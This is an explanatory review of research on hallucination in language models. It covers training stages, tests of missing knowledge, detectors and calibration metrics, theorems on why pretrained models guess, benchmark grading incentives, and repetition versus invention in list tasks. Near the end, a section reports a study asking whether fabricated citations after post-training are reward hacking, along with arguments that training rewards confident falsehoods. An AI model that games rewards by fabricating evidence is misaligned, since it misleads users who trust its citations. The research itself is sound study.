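# Detecting hallucination in language models from pretraining to the finished chat model

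## The training stages, unknown questions and the means of detection

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When asked about something outside their knowledge, these systems often make false statements in the same tone as true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, though the word has no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with the word in their titles from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. The experiments on training stages mostly study the narrow case in which a model with no documents or search engine to consult gives a wrong answer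 to a factual question and states it as fact.

The model may give a wrong answer, abstain (for instance by replying "I don't know"), or produce text that doesn't answer the question. Which of these it does, and whether a detector can catch the wrong answers, can change during training.

### One question through four stages

Suppose a minor botanist named Ilse Varnholt (a made-up name) was born in Lübeck, and a handful of web pages mention her birthplace. Someone asks a model where she was born.

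In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network on an enormous amount of text to produce a base model. At every position, training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, and the objective does not separately reward truth. If the text included the pages about Varnholt, training slightly raised the probability of "Lübeck" after her name. Without those pages, the model still assigns probabilities to towns, because a town usually follows "was born in".

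Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it produces a chat model. Developers use different recipes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete one in *Tülu 3*, built on Meta's base model Llama 3.1. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written answers, still by predicting the next token. Their dataset held 939,344 prompts, including more than a third on mathematics and about 11,000 that the model should not comply with. An example answer that names a botanist's home town trains the model to reply with a town, but the procedure does not check whether the model learned that fact in pretraining.

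Preference tuning came next. The team collected several answers to each prompt, some of them from their own SFT model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which was better. That gave 354,192 training examples. They then applied a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) that corrects for answer length. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as the reference. This stage therefore rewards answers the judge prefers. A judge that cannot look up Varnholt has to rely on something other than facts about the town, presumably tone or completeness.

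The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check replaces the judge. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises

v(x, y) − β · KL

where v is 10 if the check finds the answer correct and 0 if not, and the second term charges the model for drifting away from its starting point. (An answer that runs on without ending costs 10.) The 29,946 prompts were school and competition mathematics, plus instructions with a checkable constraint such as a fixed number of paragraphs. On a mathematics problem "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong number. No prompt asked for a fact about a person, so any change in the answer about Varnholt at this stage is a side effect.

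Accuracy alone shows little about how these stages change a model's responses to such questions. On PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects, the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 29.3% after SFT, 29.3% after DPO and 29.1% after RLVR. The scores would be the same if its responses to the remaining 70% or so had changed from hesitant guesses to firm ones, or from guesses to refusals.

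### Four ways of not knowing

An unknown question is one whose answer the model cannot give from what it learned. A question about a novelist named Varnholt could be unknown for several reasons. The pages about her may never have reached the training data, or may have left no usable trace in the model. The model may have stored her birthplace but fail to produce it when asked. A tester may have made her up. Even if she existed, a question about the title of her second novel has no answer if she never wrote one.

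A reply with an invented town or title looks equally fluent in all of these cases, so it takes more than one wrong answer to tell which case applies. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve. For example, a model may fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, even though it can say where Oasis first played.

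Their test for storage gives the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and has it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable responses, out of eight, are right in at least one of these two tasks. It counts as known if it meets the same threshold on four plain questions without the passage, two in each direction. The team tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98%, but they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason step by step.

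So much of what looks like missing knowledge in strong models is failed recall, at least for facts about subjects with a Wikipedia page. It is doubtful how far this applies to someone like Varnholt, because the benchmark leaves out people who appear only on a few scattered pages.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test for missing knowledge. It collects six answers per question, one by always choosing the likeliest token and five by random sampling, and treats a question as a gap in knowledge if none of the six is correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, 30.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were gaps by this test, while all six answers were correct for 66.0%. Some of the 30.6% would probably count as stored under Calderon's passage test, which gives the model far more context.

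Under differently worded but harmless prompts, the three models that Simhi and colleagues tested got between about 4% and 14% of the questions wrong that they had earlier answered correctly six times out of six. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful and accurate. To check that these errors differ from errors on facts the models seemed to lack, the researchers added a correction vector to each model's internal activations. The vector can bring out a fact only if the network holds it. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts, against 5–7% of the others. The gap supports the distinction, although most errors in both groups remained.

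Kim and colleagues use a test that takes less work, rewording the question about ten times to see whether any version brings out the right answer. A right answer shows that the knowledge was accessible. If every version fails, the knowledge may be missing or out of reach, but another wording might still bring it out, so the number of facts that seem inaccessible is an upper limit.

All of these tests need a correct answer for comparison. An invented botanist has no birthplace, so no rewording of the question can recover one, and Kim's procedure would group the question with the missing facts unless the model expressed some doubt. Experimenters who want to study invented names or unanswerable questions have to write them deliberately and keep them separate from the other questions from the start.

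### Three kinds of detector and two ways to score them

A detector scores how suspect each answer is. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by how much access to the model they need.

Some methods need only the model's text. A user can ask about Varnholt five times and check whether the town changes, or ask the model how sure it is. Other detectors use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote; a low average makes the answer suspect. Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, and Li's version combines repeated sampling with these probabilities. The remaining detectors use the internal activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, often by training a small classifier (a linear probe, in the simplest case) on answers already marked right or wrong. They require the model's weights and usually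 labelled data.

Researchers judge these scores in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration asks whether confidence matches accuracy: of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, for example, sort answers into ten bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

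where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. Take an invented case with 100 answers in two bins. Sixty have a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are right, a gap of 0.15. Forty have a confidence of 0.5, and 22 (55%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Suppose three wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

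Halving all five scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities of error will then trust every answer more. Training can therefore ruin a model's calibration without changing the ranking. A third measure that matters in practice is the number of confident errors, which are wrong answers with a probability high enough to pass a confidence threshold. Huang and colleagues set that threshold at 0.95.

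Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. On question answering with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a check for contradictions between repeated answers reached an AUROC of 0.74, and a probability score reached 0.76. A classifier on activations reached 0.81, though another method that reads activations reached only 0.56. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the same consistency check fell to 0.63 and the probability score to 0.67, while the classifier stayed at 0.81. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on 60% of each dataset, while the methods based on text or probabilities needed no training. All the models in the main comparison were finished chat models, so the comparison does not show how well these signals work at earlier training stages.

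### What a comparison of stages has to hold fixed

Comparing a base model with its chat version requires the same questions and the same way of deciding what each model knows. The prompt is harder to keep the same, because a base model needs a text to continue, typically a few worked examples followed by the new question, and a chat model needs markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Any measured difference could therefore come from the prompt format.

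To address this, Huang and colleagues tested chat models both in their own chat format and with the base model's plain prompt. On 22,267 questions, the chat version of Llama 3 8B made 637 confident errors in the chat format and 108 with the plain prompt, using the same weights. The exact counts may be unreliable, because the paper gives 924 confident errors for the chat version of Qwen3-8B in one place and 1,768 in another. Format can also lower ordinary accuracy. Lambert and colleagues attributed many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models that failed to follow the layout of the examples or repeated themselves. In their tables, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 34.2 on a reading test, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.4.

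Answer length also distorts measured confidence. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a base model answers with a single token, "Hamburg", at a probability of 0.3. A chat model writes a ten-token sentence in which "Hamburg" also has a probability of 0.3 and the other nine tokens have 0.99 each, so its mean is 0.88. Both models give "Hamburg" the same probability, but the extra tokens almost triple the chat model's measured confidence. Researchers can avoid this by forcing answers of equal length or by measuring only the tokens that state the fact.

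How abstentions are counted also affects the comparison between base and chat models. Suppose a base model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while its chat version answers 60, gets 36 right and declines the rest (invented figures again). Accuracy over all questions falls from 40% to 36%, but accuracy over attempted questions rises from 40% to 60%, and false statements fall from 60 to 24. These are all fair descriptions, but a paper that gives only one of them can make the same training look harmful or helpful.

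The treatment of abstentions matters just as much for detectors. Li and colleagues leave them out, which is sensible within one model but means that the detector is tested on different sets of questions when two stages abstain differently. Counting abstentions as errors is worse, because a detector can then score well by spotting "I'm not sure", which any reader can do unaided. Kim and colleagues found that existing detectors flag openly uncertain replies more readily than confident falsehoods.

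All of this requires intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Lambert and colleagues released checkpoints of Tülu 3 from after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The OLMo releases include more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanied the release of weights, training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, and *Olmo 3* (2025) accompanied the release of every stage and data point of the successor. Zephyr, an older model, has a shorter chain. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces it from the base model Mistral 7B through one SFT checkpoint to the final version, which is a DPO release according to *Coopshift* (2026). The checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 that *Coopshift* calls "aligned" are also from before RLVR. In other papers "aligned" may mean the finished model, so it is worth checking which file the researchers loaded.

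Even a full chain of checkpoints provides limited evidence. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that comparing public checkpoints is observational and does not isolate the effect of one training objective. Both the data and the method changed between Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, so attributing a difference to DPO itself would require rerunning the stage with one of the two held constant.

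For many models, the chain of public checkpoints is incomplete or missing. Qwen 3's weights are public, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that the model's data mixture and post-SFT checkpoints are not, so the paper uses OLMo 3 to compare training stages. Developers of closed models release even less. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), systems such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and their developers have not released the full details. An outsider can question the finished model and examine its text, and sometimes its token probabilities, but has no earlier version to compare it with.

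## Why a pretrained model guesses and why grading keeps it guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked chat models about the paper's first author, the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, since he was born in autumn. They also asked three models, without web search, for the title of his dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek-R1 gave a title on algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama 4 Scout gave one on learning to play games, from MIT in 2007. The correct title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

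According to the paper, pretraining produces a model that guesses, and the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to train the guessing away. The first claim rests on a set of theorems and the second on an argument about incentives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) supported the incentive argument with an experiment in a revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

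### From judging text to generating it

The theorems relate generating text to the yes-or-no problem of judging whether a given text is valid. A model that generates only valid text has in effect solved the judging problem too. So where validity is impossible to judge, a model must generate some invalid text.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts V and errors E, with "I don't know" among the valid ones. Kalai and colleagues assume that the pretraining text contains no errors at all. Real text has plenty, so real models should do worse than the theorem requires. The judging test draws half of its items from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from the errors. The language model takes the test through its own probabilities: it labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. For any base model, then,

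err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The left side, err, is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the model mislabels. |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The set A contains all texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the absolute difference between the probability that the model gives to A as a whole and the share of real text that falls in A. δ therefore measures calibration only at the threshold 1/|E|.

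The proof treats mislabelled errors and mislabelled valid texts separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it generates that error with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test. If it labels a valid text as an error, it gives that text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so these texts together get at most |V| / |E|. If a large share of real text falls below the threshold, a calibrated model must generate texts from below it about as often as they occur in real text. Valid texts can account for only a small part of that probability, so most of what the model generates there must be errors.

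We can check the bound by hand for a birthday. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error, including the true one. If real text always gives the date, the true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No reply is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 0, or about 0.995, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

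The inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The rule for counting letters is simple, but a model that receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" has trouble applying it. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and gets it right. Large models rarely make spelling or grammar errors because they represent those patterns well.

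### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The bound is weak if δ is large, but the pretraining loss gives a reason to expect a small δ. This loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over real text x, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Predicting token by token gives the same total, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text.

Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to the set A, but only 50% of real text falls in A. We multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so lowering s slightly reduces the loss. The size of this slope is δ. If δ is not zero, changing s slightly would improve the model, and training should lead to this adjustment if the network is flexible enough. The argument covers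 calibration at only one threshold, which is a weaker property than a low ECE. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards, which is consistent with the argument.

The same loss penalises unfounded confidence. If all 365 dates are equally likely, a model that spreads its probability evenly has an average loss of ln 365, about 5.9, while one that puts 90% on a single date and spreads the rest evenly averages about 8.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards the even spread, which is accurate when it has no information about the date. But the program draws one date from that spread and prints it in the same tone as any fact, so a user who asks once doesn't see the spread. DeepSeek's three birthdays look like draws of this kind, although DeepSeek-V3 is a chat model and the theorem concerns base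 models.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but the calibration assumption rules it out. In the birthday example, such a model gives a probability of 1 to a reply that real text never contains, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model that only recites its training documents also makes no errors, but it fails calibration in a similar way because it gives zero probability to new true statements that people will write.

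So the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, also allows that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero. The talk is at odds with a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024), summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can agree with a computable true answer on every input. Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether an abstention counts as a failure to agree.

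### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model should err on birthdays when it has seen some people's and not others'. Suppose someone reads ten statements about birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. Because two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, Turing's method estimates a 2-in-10 chance that the next statement will be about someone new. In general, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once estimates how much of the distribution the sample has missed.

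Kalai and Vempala applied this to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a post saying that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts of this kind that it generates. Their setting had no prompts and no "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both. In their version each question c has one correct answer, which chance picks uniformly from a set of possible answers, and the training text gives either that answer or an abstention. With a probability of at least 99%,

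err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

If 100 million training examples are about birthdays and 20 million people's birthdays appear only once, then sr is 0.20, the second term is 2/364 or 0.005, and the third is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must then err on at least 18% of questions drawn from the same distribution. With one million examples and the same sr, the third term grows to 0.118 and the lower bound falls to about 8%. The paper's rule of thumb, that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors, leaves out these corrections.

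In the proof, given in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the errors come from questions that training never covered, not from facts it covered once. Training has no bearing on the answers to those questions, so the proof can treat them as if they were chosen at random after training ended. Any judge then does no better than a coin toss on them. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that comes close to the lower bound. It memorises every answer it has seen, even once. For the rest, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. All of its errors are on people it never read about. A real network may also forget something it saw once, which would add errors beyond those in the bound.

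*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rises roughly in line with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The formula permits this because greater miscalibration (a larger δ) allows fewer errors.

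It is less clear how well the assumptions fit real text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in Kalai and Vempala's framework is whatever the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because it leaves a model almost no chance of stating a new truth. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. The models found more correct answers that were absent from the training data when more of the training facts appeared only once. Ilse Varnholt, the invented botanist, has a German surname, so Lübeck is a better guess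 for her birthplace than Lima. A model can therefore beat chance, though it still cannot be sure.

The wrong dissertation titles are harder to explain with this theory. Authors and libraries list publications in many places, so titles should rarely appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala noted this in 2023 and suggested that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, the wrong birthdays and the wrong dissertation titles have different causes, and only the birthdays illustrate the once-seen result.

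### Guessing without checking

Scott Alexander's blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that the word "hallucination" makes guessing, an ordinary strategy, look like madness. In school he guessed on multiple-choice questions, but when a history test asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, he never wrote "John Smith", even though a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right is better than none. Being caught making up a name is embarrassing, and a language model doesn't feel that embarrassment. In his view, guessing is the default, and post-training explains why models ever stop.

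He is right that the output is a best guess, but his reason, that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, does not hold for pretraining. Pretraining penalizes misplaced confidence, which is why the model with 90% on one date had the higher loss. But it doesn't reward "I don't know" where the real text continues with a date.

A base model may even have learned enough to infer that a question has no answer yet. All its training data was written before a certain year, so the model could in principle infer that nobody can name the president of Russia in 2080. By default, this is unlikely to affect its output, because its task is to continue a document, and most documents that begin by mentioning the president in a given year go on to give a name. If the prompt presents the text as the output of a careful system that admits ignorance, "I don't know" becomes a likely continuation.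 Post-training can make this the normal response by adding examples that answer such questions with "I don't know". How well this works depends on how well the model can identify the questions it can answer.

### What a guess is worth under different grading

Developers can train a model to abstain, but chat models still guess. In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues trace this to how benchmarks award points. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. This holds however the model distributes probability across the possible answers. Even guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

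A penalty changes the sum. Choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth 0. The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table applies this to an answer with 60% confidence and to a random birthday.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score of a random birthday |
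|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −8.97 |

A model that is 60% confident scores better on average by answering under the first two rules and by abstaining under the others. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects.) Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question itself, so that the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

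"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

### Does grading explain what developers train for?

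The arithmetic shows which reply earns the most points on a test, but not that developers train for those points. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed explanation is that developers choose data, methods and final models by their benchmark scores, so they are less likely to adopt a change that makes a model abstain more, because it lowers accuracy.

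Kalai and colleagues tested this step in *Nature* on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple remedy for guessing, they had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost a point. It lowered accuracy for the other three models too, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it every time. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy helped at every penalty. It also helped with no penalty, where it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. But stating the rule was not enough to make the models cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

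In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt said errors carried no penalty, which counts against the idea that models always answer as if taking an exam. Without that instruction, it must have been withholding answers, some of them correct, even though abstaining earned nothing. The other three models hardly changed. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also rank abstaining above answering wrongly, and its GPT-5-mini abstains far more than the earlier o4-mini, with slightly lower accuracy. Developers do sometimes accept lower scores for fewer errors, so leaderboards can only partly explain why models guess.

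The argument that grading encourages guessing is stronger where a right-or-wrong check is itself the training reward, as in Tülu 3's last stage, because it doesn't depend on leaderboards. But applying it to invented birthdays requires assuming that guessing learned on mathematics problems carries over to factual questions. *The System Hallucination Scale* lists, alongside the grading account, evidence that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, so preference tuning could also reward confident falsehoods without any benchmark.

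Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of such rewards in released models. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve checkpoints from different training stages, and the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. A scoring model that had learned only the surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This fits the idea that training rewards the appearance of evidence. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting any data, that the increase would be largest where fabrication is most tempting, and it wasn't. The post-trained models may have just been better at following the prompt, which asked for citations. Separating these explanations would require training the same model twice and changing only the reward,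 which neither Naboulsi nor Kalai and colleagues did.

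## What models produce when they lack the answer

A model that lacks a fact may invent one, or it may repeat the same line until it reaches its length limit. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treated repetition and invention as two fallbacks for the same situation, and asked what determines which one a model uses.

"From Loops to Oops" (Ivgi et al., 2024) found that this behavior changes in a consistent order as models get stronger. Weak models mostly repeat themselves, stronger ones invent facts, and those in between produce what the paper calls degenerate text, which rephrases earlier sentences or follows a fixed pattern without copying exactly. The experiments used the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

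### Lists with more lines than answers

Most of the experiments use TriviaFacts, a set of 95 questions with short, complete and well-known answers. Each prompt is the start of a list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", with "1." on the next line. The rings have five colours, so a model that fills all 25 lines has to put something else in the other 20. Except when testing the effect of randomness, the team generated the lists with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

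When one model had to list 25 planets in our solar system, it named the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It filled the remaining 12 lines by going round the last four names again. The study counts this as 8 correct facts, 5 hallucinations and 12 repetitions. (Astronomers did once call all five of the wrong ones planets, so even the errors have some basis.)

Degenerate text is easier to see in prose. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the Spanish actress Elsa Pataky with correct facts about her films and birth, then invented two brothers and a pair of actor parents. Next it described her films again in different words, which is the degenerate part, and finally it repeated its opening sentences word for word.

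Because degenerate text takes so many forms, the researchers did not count it in the lists. A program labelled each new item correct if it was close enough to a known answer, and a hallucination otherwise. It labelled any repeated item a repetition. It also recorded whether the model ended the text, moved on to another topic or lost the list format. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that this processing was correct in over 95% of cases.

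They repeated the test on 100 questions from QAMPARI, an existing dataset with answers from Wikipedia. One question is about manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami. The answer key omits a Spider-Man series he drew, so some answers counted as hallucinations in this dataset are true. The team made a version called FakeQAMPARI by replacing the subjects with invented ones. No manga by "Haru Tanemura" exists, so every title a model gives is wrong.

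The biographies covered 125 people at five levels of fame, and ChatGPT 3.5 labeled each claim by checking it against Wikipedia. These labels are less reliable. In the Pataky biography, the claim that *The Orphanage* is a film counts as correct the first time and as a hallucination later, and several reworded claims count as new facts.

### Size, pretraining and instruction tuning

Pythia gives the cleanest comparison of model sizes, because EleutherAI trained all eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same way. The small models recalled few facts and repeated them. The larger ones gave more correct facts, but also more invented ones. The pattern held when the prompt no longer asked for 25 items. From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. On FakeQAMPARI, the invented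 share of answers rose from about 15% in models below a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend on real questions, although the researchers left out Llama 2 13B because its output was so poor that they suspected a faulty upload.

The amount of pretraining had a similar effect. After its first 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. At later checkpoints it repeated itself less and produced more facts, both correct and invented. Pythia-12B and two OLMo models changed the same way. For OLMo-7B, the checkpoints listed in the code repository for *From Loops to Oops* run from 4 billion to almost 2.5 trillion tokens. It makes sense that correct and invented facts increase together, since a model needs to know what manga titles look like before it can make up a plausible one.

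Ivgi and colleagues compared the Pythia, OLMo and Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions (for Pythia, this was Dolly, from Databricks). On average, the tuned models repeated themselves less and invented more. The change was larger in OLMo and Llama, which had more fine-tuning than Dolly. Ivgi and colleagues report that the increase in invention in these families is almost double "between scales", which could mean between base and tuned models or between small and large ones.

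The tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception. It often stopped early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer correct, repeated and invented facts.

This comparison cannot show which part of post-training matters. The repository lists both an SFT checkpoint and a final instruct version of OLMo-7B, but the study discusses instruction tuning as a single step.

### More inventions without a higher error rate

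The share of a model's output that is invented is different from the error rate among the distinct facts it gives. In the list of planets, 5 of the 25 lines were invented, or 20%. But the model gave only 13 different facts, and 5 of those were wrong, or 38%. The hypothetical figures below show how the two rates can differ.

| Model | Correct | Invented | Repeated | Unfilled | Invented share of 25 lines | Error rate among different facts |
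|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 12% | 43% |
| Stronger | 8 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 24% | 43% |
| Stronger, stops early | 4 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 12% | 43% |

The stronger model invents twice as much as the weak one, but each fact it states is just as likely to be true. Stopping early halves the share it invents without making its facts more reliable. The tuned Llama 3 70B resembles the last row in that it invented less overall, but the error rate among its facts rose slightly.

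The design of the task also contributes to the trend. No TriviaFacts question has more than 15 right answers, so a model that fills all 25 lines has to repeat or invent at least ten items. Because the total is fixed, a model that repeats less must give more correct facts or invent more. The prompts without a number don't ask for 25 items, but base models rarely stop by themselves, so these prompts don't completely remove the pressure to keep adding items.

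In the biography task, which doesn't set a number of facts to write, larger Pythia models wrote more facts about the least-known people and got a larger proportion of them wrong. Ivgi and colleagues acknowledge that Min and colleagues, who devised the method for checking biographies, found that larger models within a family were generally more precise. So there is better evidence that stronger models replace repetitions with invented facts than that their individual facts are less reliable.

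### Why randomness turns loops into inventions

A calculation by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, helps to explain why a model would repeat itself when it could guess. Suppose that in the training data the right next step follows with probability 1 − p, and an easy step, such as restating something, follows with probability p. A model that cannot tell the right step from the other candidates, n in total, does best in training by giving each of them

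(1 − p) / n

while the easy step keeps its full probability p. If p is 0.3 and there are ten candidates, each candidate gets 0.07. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step, although the model gives a total of 0.7 to doing something new.

Pipis and colleagues were describing reasoning steps, but the same calculation applies to a list of facts. Sampling from these probabilities produces a new item 70% of the time, and nine out of ten new items are wrong. Ivgi and colleagues saw this trade-off in Pythia-12B. When they raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, the model repeated less, invented more and gave fewer correct facts. If the first token of a correct fact has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always chooses it, while sampling misses it almost half the time.

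### What a reader or a detector can see

Both people and programs can easily spot a loop. Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens in a text by its total number of tokens. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically score 0.7 to 0.8, while biographies written by the weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. This measure requires no access to the model and no knowledge of the subject, but it can't catch an invention, because a wrong entry such as "Vesta" adds as much variety to a list of planets as "Venus" does.

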